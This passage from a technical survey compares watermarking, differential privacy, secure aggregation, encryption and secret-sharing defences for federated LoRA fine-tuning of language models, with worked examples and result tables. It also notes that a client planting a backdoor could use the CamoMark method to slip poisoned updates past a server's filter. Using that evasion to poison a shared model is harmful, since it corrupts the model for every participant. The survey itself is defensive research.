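Their own method, CamoMark, leaves the text unchanged but adjusts the vectors $E$ that represent its tokens so that the resulting gradient $g$ looks ordinary:

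$$\min_{E}\ \left\| g(E) - g_{\text{ref}} \right\|^2 + \lambda R(E, E_0)$$

Here $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the client's estimate of a normal gradient, and the second term keeps $E$ close to the original vectors $E_0$. When 3.3% of the data was watermarked, the test on a Qwen model gave a p-value of 0.018, meaning about 18 in 1,000 models that had never seen the text would score at least as high. With 13.3%, the p-value was about $5 \times 10^{-11}$. A small client in a large federation would therefore have weak evidence, because its watermarked text would be a small share of the training data.

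A client trying to plant a backdoor could probably also use this method to disguise its updates from the filter, which exists to stop such clients.

### Finding out which client leaked the model

If every client receives the same file, a watermark in it can show that a leaked model came from the federation but not which client leaked it. *FedTracker* (2022) addressed this by adding a mark for each client, but reading that mark requires access to the leaked model's parameters, whereas EmbTracker only needs to query the model.

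The server derives a trigger word for each client from the client's digital signature. It then trains a single word vector that makes the model give a preset response, and writes this vector into each client's copy as the entry for that client's trigger word. If a leaked model turns up, the server tries all the trigger words, and the one that works identifies the client. Zhao, Hu and colleagues report success rates near 100%, and accuracy usually within one or two points of an unmarked model.

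This method has a serious gap for an adapter federation because the mark is in the base model's word vectors, so LoRA matrices leaked on their own don't carry it. If the base model is public, a client can also find the altered vector by comparing its copy with the original. Zhao, Hu and colleagues assume that clients don't know about the marks and don't work together.

That assumption conflicts with a basic protection against malicious servers, in which clients compare hashes of the files they receive. This comparison will reveal the marks, but clients that skip it are easier to attack. Even a successful match may not settle a dispute, because the server has every client's version and could have leaked one itself.

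### Watermarks for LoRA modules

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, designed a watermark for LoRA itself. The owner places a secret, fixed $r \times r$ matrix $C$, called a *passport*, between the two trainable ones, so that the change to the weights is $BCA$. For some training batches the owner uses a second passport, $C_p$, instead. After training, the owner splits $C$ into two factors, $C_1C_2$, and releases $B' = BC_1$ and $A' = C_2A$, which look like an ordinary adapter. The owner keeps $B$, $A$ and both passports secret and can use $B$ and $A$ to extract $C$ from a suspicious copy:

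$$C = B^{+}\,B'A'\,A^{+}$$

($B^{+}$ and $A^{+}$ are pseudo-inverses, which cancel $B$ and $A$.)

The passport was hard to remove. Oh and colleagues could still detect it after another epoch of training on the same or different data, and after reducing the adapter's rank from 32 to as low as 1. Pruning erased it only when 99.9% of the weights were set to zero, which badly damaged the model.

Extraction can convince the owner but not a court, because a thief can make up a passport too. For example, at rank 1 with a single input and output, all three matrices are numbers. If the released product is 6, the owner may say it is $1 \times 2 \times 3$, with 2 as the passport, and the thief can claim it is $2 \times 3 \times 1$, with 3 as the passport. Oh and colleagues therefore have a second test for disputes, in which the claimant must present two passports, one of which reproduces the released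 adapter exactly, and the model must work about equally well with either.

As the main text defines it, this test has two weaknesses. It only requires the two passports to give different weights, so a thief could invent one and multiply it by 1.001 to get the other. It also requires an exact match, so the real owner would fail on a copy that someone had trained further or pruned, even though extraction still works on such copies. The owner could make the proof more reliable by depositing a hash of the secret matrices with a third party before releasing the adapter. A thief could still invent a passport, but could not show that it predates the owner's.

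Merging is less well studied. Oh and colleagues' main experiments don't cover it, but the extraction formula gives an idea of what would happen. If a thief averages the adapter with another one that makes the change $D$, the owner extracts

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,C + \tfrac{1}{2}\,B^{+} D A^{+}$$

Half of the passport remains, and whether a statistical test can detect it depends on the size of the second term. *LoRAGuard* (2025) uses a pair of watermarks, called Yin and Yang, for models that the owner can only query. They are meant to show whether someone added the adapter to a model or subtracted it to remove a behaviour.

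Creators of image adapters often see only the images that others make with them. *AuthenLoRA* (2025) therefore trains the adapter to put an invisible mark in every image it helps to generate, and adds a training term to reduce false alarms. *LoRA-Key* (2026) avoids retraining by combining one reusable watermark adapter with each adapter a creator releases. If the combination is a plain sum, a thief with two releases could look for the watermark in the directions they share, much as Spectral DeTuning recovers a shared base model from its tuned versions.

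### Copies without the mark

A thief can avoid marks in the parameters by training a new adapter on text generated with the stolen one, as in Trans-LoRA. The new matrices then contain neither a SEAL passport nor a FedIPR string. Triggers are also likely to disappear unless the generated text includes them. Marks in the training text may last longer. Huang and colleagues report that CamoMark stayed detectable in most of their removal tests, which included distillation. The absence of a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a model was developed independently.

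An owner also has to find a copy before testing it. If a drug company keeps using a consortium's adapter inside its own laboratories, the owner can neither see the parameters nor query the model, so a watermark is of little use without a contract that allows inspections. The federation could instead keep the adapter on a server and let members query it, but then hospitals would have to send it their patients' records.

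## What noise and encryption protect, and what they cost

A watermark can help an owner prove that someone copied an adapter, but it doesn't protect the patients whose letters were used in training. To protect those patients, clients can add random noise to their updates or encrypt the updates. Noise limits what anyone can learn about a single record, but it makes the model less accurate. Encryption keeps the server from reading a client's update and hardly affects accuracy, but the finished adapter reveals as much as it would without encryption.

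### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the output of training. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means a tighter limit, and $\delta$ is a small extra allowance. If an attacker's test wrongly flags 1% of the records outside the training data and $\delta$ is negligible, the test can correctly flag at most 2.7% of the training records at $\varepsilon = 1$ and at most 20% at $\varepsilon = 3$. At $\varepsilon = 6$ the limit is above 99%, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing, though real attacks usually fall well short of the limit. The guarantee also applies to each record, not each patient, so a patient with ten letters in the data, each protected at $\varepsilon = 1$, is protected only at $\varepsilon = 10$.

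The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, changes how a client computes each gradient. The client shortens any record's gradient $g_j$ that is longer than a bound $C$, adds up the results, adds Gaussian noise, and divides by the batch size $b$:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{j} \frac{g_j}{\max(1, \|g_j\|/C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

With $C = 1$, clipping scales the gradient $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, down to $(0.6, 0.8)$. Without clipping, one unusual letter could shift the sum by any amount, so no fixed level of noise would hide it. The noise multiplier $\sigma$ depends on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the number of steps and the share of the records in each batch.

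The noise stays the same size however many records are in the batch. Each record's gradient is clipped to a length of at most $C$, so the sum over 200 records can reach $200C$, while the sum over five can reach at most $5C$. A small clinic therefore loses the most accuracy to noise, and its records are also the easiest to reconstruct.

The protection also depends on who adds the noise. *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two settings. If the clients trust the server, they send exact updates and the server adds noise to the combined result. This protects the records from fellow clients and outsiders but not from the server. Chen and colleagues' noise tests had the same weakness. If the clients don't trust the server, each must add noise before sending anything. This protects their records even from a malicious server, because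 clipping limits each record's influence whatever model the server sends.

The stronger protection reduces accuracy more, because independent noise from 100 clients totals ten times the noise the server would add once.

### Noise in two matrices

With LoRA, the client adds noise to both matrices. If $N_1$ is the noise in $B$ and $N_2$ the noise in $A$, the change to the model becomes

$$(B + N_1)(A + N_2) = BA + BN_2 + N_1A + N_1N_2$$

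In a rank-1 module with a single input and output, the adapter matrices and the noise added to them are all single numbers. Suppose $B = 0.2$ and $A = 1$, with noise $N_1 = 0.5$ added to $B$ and $N_2 = -0.4$ added to $A$. Without noise, the update is $BA = 0.2$. The noise adds three terms, $BN_2 = -0.08$, $N_1A = 0.5$ and $N_1N_2 = -0.2$, so the result is 0.42. Doubling both noise values doubles the first two terms and quadruples the third.

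Sun, Li and colleagues simulated the product term $N_1N_2$ for a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix at rank $r = 8$. If each noise entry has standard deviation $\sigma$, this term is about $\sigma\sqrt{r}$ times as large as the noise full fine-tuning would add. They calculate that a run on the film-review dataset SST-2 at $\varepsilon = 6$ needs $\sigma = 0.99$, which would give LoRA about three times as much noise as full fine-tuning.

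That comparison overstates the effect of one step, because a real step also multiplies the noise by the learning rate and the clipping bound, and divides it by the batch size. With the largest learning rate and bound they tried for LoRA (0.1 and 10) and their batches of 200, each entry gets noise of about 0.005, and the product term is only about 1% of the noise in full fine-tuning. The product term becomes important as noise accumulates. Over their 10,000 steps, the noise in each matrix could grow a hundredfold, making the product roughly as large as the noise in full fine-tuning.

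LoRA can still be the better choice when a client must add noise for privacy. *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024) found that this noise harmed full fine-tuning much more than it harmed LoRA, which agrees with the earlier results on small updates.

### Freezing A

Sun, Li and colleagues' method, *FFA-LoRA* ("federated freeze A"), removes the product term by freezing $A$ at its random starting values and training only $B$. The noisy change is then $(B + N_1)A = BA + N_1A$. Freezing $A$ also halves the traffic and solves LoRA's averaging problem, because averaging the $B_i$ and then multiplying by $A$ gives exactly the average of the products $B_iA$.

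They tested it on RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, with three clients and noise added by each client. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over 20 runs:

| Privacy | MNLI, LoRA | MNLI, FFA-LoRA | QNLI, LoRA | QNLI, FFA-LoRA | SST-2, LoRA | SST-2, FFA-LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 82.0 | 85.1 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| $\varepsilon = 6$ | 39.5 | 78.8 | 85.0 | 87.3 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
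| $\varepsilon = 3$ | 35.8 | 77.4 | 83.9 | 86.2 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| $\varepsilon = 1$ | 33.8 | 75.1 | 78.9 | 81.5 | 92.1 | 92.5 |

With noise added, LoRA did no better on MNLI than guessing among the three possible answers, while FFA-LoRA lost ten points of accuracy. On SST-2, the noise lowered both methods' accuracy by about two points, and freezing $A$ made almost no difference.

The collapse on MNLI may have more to do with the set-up than with LoRA. Each client had 90% of its examples from a single class, which makes the clients' updates conflict. *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* found no benefit from FFA-LoRA, with or without privacy. But the server clipped the updates in that test, and FFA-LoRA was designed for clients that do not trust the server.

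Without noise, the server can still read mixtures of the compressed inputs from the gradient for $B$. FISGuard, which also freezes $A$, blocks only one membership test. When clients add enough noise, each record has the protection that $\varepsilon$ describes, whatever $A$ is. The server still learns when each client takes part and usually how many examples that client has, and it may be able to tell which field of medicine the records come from.

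### Alternating between the two matrices

A frozen $A$ also limits what the adapter can learn. In *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Liu, Miao and colleagues keep both matrices trainable. They name three problems with noisy federated LoRA:

- The gradient for each matrix depends on the other matrix, so when both change at once, each adjusts to a version of the other that is already out of date.
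- The noise in the two matrices multiplies.
- The combined model tends to settle where the loss is sharply curved, so small disturbances do a lot of harm.

The LA-LoRA method updates $B$ in one local step and $A$ in the next. It smooths the noisy gradient by replacing each number with a weighted average of itself and its four nearest neighbours, with weights of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. This roughly halves independent noise, but it also blurs the gradient itself, because neighbouring entries in a weight matrix, unlike neighbouring pixels, need not be related.

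Alternation eliminates the product of the noises, as they write, but only within a single step. The noise from the step on $B$ remains when the client adds noise to $A$, so after two steps the model again contains $(B + N_1)(A + N_2)$. Any benefit must therefore come from something else, such as the better-matched gradients or fewer noisy updates to each matrix.

The benefit was large for images. The table compares LA-LoRA with LoRA, FFA-LoRA and RoLoRA, which switches matrices between rounds instead of between steps. The image model was Swin-B, with 88 million parameters, and the language scores are averages over four tasks for RoBERTa-base:

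| Method | CIFAR-100, no noise | CIFAR-100, $\varepsilon = 1$ | Tiny-ImageNet, no noise | Tiny-ImageNet, $\varepsilon = 1$ | Language, no noise | Language, $\varepsilon = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA | 83.2 | 56.0 | 81.4 | 30.2 | 85.9 | 84.3 |
| FFA-LoRA | 81.7 | 61.9 | 80.8 | 39.3 | 86.8 | 85.1 |
| RoLoRA | 83.3 | 67.9 | 81.0 | 43.9 | 87.5 | 85.8 |
| LA-LoRA | 84.2 | 74.6 | 82.6 | 60.7 | 88.4 | 86.6 |

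On Tiny-ImageNet, smoothing alone raised LoRA's accuracy from 30.2% to 48.1%, and alternation alone raised it to 52.7%. Language models lost less than two points with any method. Llama-2-7B averaged 89.4% with LA-LoRA at $\varepsilon = 1$, and 88.1% with LoRA.

The amount of noise explains little of the accuracy lost on images. LoRA scored 30.6% on Tiny-ImageNet at $\varepsilon = 3$ and 30.2% at $\varepsilon = 1$, although the noise was nearly three times as large. Clipping may reduce accuracy more than noise does. Uneven data also reduces accuracy. With a smaller image model at $\varepsilon = 3$, LoRA reached 76.1% on CIFAR-100 when one party trained on all the data, but 45.4% in the federation.

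#### How much privacy these numbers represent

The values of $\varepsilon$ in the table describe protection against a third party who sees the final model. To get the value for protection against the server, Liu and colleagues multiply $\varepsilon$ by $\sqrt{N/q}$, where $N$ is the number of clients and $q$ is the fraction of them that takes part in each round. An $\varepsilon$ of 1 becomes 4 in the image tests and 10 in the language tests.

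Even the third-party values look too low for the noise they used. For $\varepsilon = 3$ on Tiny-ImageNet, the noise multiplier was 0.098, so one record can shift the sum of gradients by ten standard deviations of the noise. Each client has about 12,500 images on average and draws 16 per step, which gives a record a 0.13% chance of being in the batch. Suppose an observer who knows all the other records sees one such step and checks for a shift of more than five standard deviations. The observer would find one with probability 0.13% if the record is in the data and 0.00003% if it is not. With $\varepsilon = 3$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the first of these probabilities could be at most 0.0016%. (Averaging over the four clients in a round reduces the shift to about five standard deviations, which is still far too visible.)

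Liu and colleagues say they add up the privacy loss of all the steps, and this total cannot be smaller than the loss from one step. All the methods used the same noise, so their ranking is still informative. But accuracy at a true $\varepsilon$ of 1 would probably be lower, and the small drops in accuracy on language tasks are not yet good evidence that strong privacy reduces accuracy only slightly.

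### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides each client's update behind random masks that cancel out in the sum. Suppose three clients have updates of 5, 2 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret random number: 7 for clients 1 and 2, 3 for clients 1 and 3, and 6 for clients 2 and 3. One member of each pair adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

| Client | Update | Masks | What it sends |
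| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | +7, +3 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | −7, +6 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | −3, −6 | −5 |
| Sum | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The server learns the sum, 11, because the masks cancel. In practice the clients do the arithmetic modulo a large number and draw the masks evenly from the whole range, so a masked update reveals nothing by itself. They generate the masks for a whole adapter from short shared seeds, so the updates hardly grow.

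If client 3 loses its connection after the others have applied their masks, the server gets 16 instead of 7, because the masks they shared with client 3, with values 3 and 6, no longer cancel. Clients therefore give each other pieces of their seeds in advance, so that the remaining clients can reconstruct the missing masks. Pairing every client with every other takes 4,950 pairs for 100 clients, so newer protocols pair each client with only some of the others. For five drug companies, the extra work would be negligible.

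Accuracy does not suffer, but the server still sees the sum, which is the same as the update from one larger batch. If ten clients each train on two sentences of 20 tokens, the server gets an update covering 400 tokens. That is too many for the span test on a rank-8 adapter, but not on the widest adapters that Chen and colleagues attacked. The server would recover text without knowing which client it came from, though a name in the text could still identify someone.

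Collusion is a bigger weakness. A server that controls clients 2 and 3 can subtract their updates from the total of 11 to get client 1's. A malicious server can get a similar result by sending the other clients an adapter that barely responds to their data, as in NeuroImprint.

Secure aggregation also lets each client add less noise for differential privacy. If each of 100 clients adds independent noise with a tenth of the standard deviation that a trusted server would have used, the sum contains the full amount of noise. The server sees only the sum, so it learns no more than an outsider would, provided that enough clients add their share honestly and keep it secret from the server.

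### Encrypted updates

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. Adding the encrypted forms of 5, 2 and 4 gives an encrypted 11, which only someone with the key can decrypt. *FedShield-LLM* (Mia and Amini, 2025) encrypts LoRA updates with CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic, and sets the less important LoRA parameters to zero. Mia and Amini tested this on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using medical, financial, mathematical and general instructions. They describe the extra computation as moderate and the loss in performance as negligible. The encryption itself should barely reduce accuracy, since CKKS introduces only tiny rounding errors.

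The added traffic is a more serious problem. One common CKKS setting turns 4,096 numbers, which take up 8 KB at two bytes each, into a ciphertext of about 400 KB. A rank-8 adapter on two attention matrices in every layer of Llama-2-7B would grow from about 8 MB to about 400 MB, which is manageable for a hospital with a good connection. The full model would grow to about 650 GB, so this kind of encryption is practical mainly because adapters are small.

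The protection encryption gives depends on who has the key. A server that has it can decrypt every update. If the clients share one key, a single client that passes it on exposes all the others. Mia and Amini also acknowledge a risk when the server evaluates the decrypted model, because the combined LoRA parameters contain knowledge from private data. Their pruning step is meant to reduce this risk, but pruning gradients was a weak defence against reconstruction in Chen and colleagues' tests.

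### Training on secret shares

Under secure aggregation or encrypted updates, the client can still read the model. *PriFFT*, by You, Dong and colleagues (2025), also protects the trainable parameters from clients. The server splits each parameter into two random-looking shares, and the client does the same with its records. They exchange shares and train together, so neither sees the other's original values.

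Suppose the client's input is 3, split into 10 and −7, and the server's parameter is 2, split into 6 and −4. The server keeps the 10 and the 6, and the client keeps the −7 and the −4. Their product is

$$(10 - 7)(6 - 4) = 60 - 40 - 42 + 28 = 6$$

The server can compute the 60 and the client the 28, but each of the two middle terms needs a number from each side, so the parties have to communicate for every such multiplication. Functions like softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, need even more work. For these, PriFFT uses *function secret sharing*, which splits the function into two parts. Each party evaluates its part on a masked input, and the two results add up to the right answer.

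At the same accuracy, PriFFT fine-tunes 2.23 times as fast as an implementation based on ABY2, an existing secret-sharing system, and sends about a quarter as much data. If the user accepts an accuracy loss of up to 1%, it is 5.43 times as fast and sends a twentieth as much. Both comparisons are with another cryptographic method, so a hospital would still need to know how much slower PriFFT is than ordinary LoRA.

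PriFFT assumes that both parties follow the protocol. The server also has the combined parameters in every round, so it can study them as it could with secure aggregation. Hiding a secret base model would require splitting its frozen weights too, because PriFFT splits only the trainable parameters, which are a tiny part of the model in adapter training.

### AEGIS

A client can also protect just the parts of a gradient that known attacks use. *AEGIS* (2026) does this for full fine-tuning. It freezes the attention matrices so that they have no gradient to attack. It also adds noise to the gradients of the feed-forward layers and to the token-embedding gradient, which would otherwise reveal which words occurred.

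The tests covered 11 models, from BERT-base to LLaMA-2-13B. The defence cut DAGER's ROUGE-1 score from close to 100 on most of them to between 2 and 9 in the detailed results, although the paper's text gives a maximum of 0.5. On GPT-2, two related attacks, SOMP and FedSpy-LLM, scored zero.

GRAB, which matches gradients instead of using the span test, was harder to stop. Its score fell from 66.0 to 28.3 on film reviews, but only from 53.3 to 46.3 on encyclopedia text, and on three sentences of dialogue it rose from 38.8 to 52.6. The designers also tested the defence against attackers who know about it and look for text in the feed-forward gradients. They had to replace those gradients entirely with noise to stop these attackers on both GPT-2 models tested.

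In that setting the feed-forward layers learn nothing from the client's records, and the attention matrices are frozen. The designers report that the defended models perform as well as undefended ones, but GPT-2's accuracy in their comparison was only 38%, with or without the defence. A comparison with the untuned model would show whether the defended one had learned much.

AEGIS adds only 10% to 22% to the time per step, but it has no differential privacy guarantee. Its evaluation also did not cover FedAvg, a malicious server, or a server that averages out the noise over many rounds. AEGIS fits adapter training poorly because clients that train only adapters do not send embedding gradients, and freezing the attention layers would disable any LoRA modules there.

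### Which defence covers which threat

The table covers the case where each defence is used alone and clients run software they control. "Outsider" means someone who has the finished adapter and its base model.

| Defence | Curious server | Malicious server | Fellow client | Outsider | Theft of the base model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise added by clients | Limits what it learns about each record | Same limit | Same limit or better | Same limit or better | No protection |
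| Noise added by the server | No protection | No protection | Limits what it learns about each record | Same limit | No protection |
| Secure aggregation | Sees only the sum | Can isolate one client by sending different files or using fake clients | Still gets the combined adapter | No protection | No protection |
| Homomorphic encryption (FedShield-LLM) | Cannot read updates without the key | Same, unless a client gives it the key | Still gets the combined adapter | No protection | No protection |
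| Secret-shared training (PriFFT) | Sees only the combined parameters | Not covered | Cannot read the trainable parameters during training | No protection | Covers only the weights that the server splits |
| Frozen $A$ without noise (FFA-LoRA, FISGuard) | FISGuard blocks one membership test | Can choose $A$ to reveal more | No guarantee | Lower membership scores in some tests | No protection |
| AEGIS | Stopped three of four published attacks | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | No protection |
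| Compressed proxy model | No protection | Makes tampering harder to detect | No protection | No protection | Partial, since clients get many original weights |
| Watermarks | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection | Can help to prove copying if the mark is in the base model |
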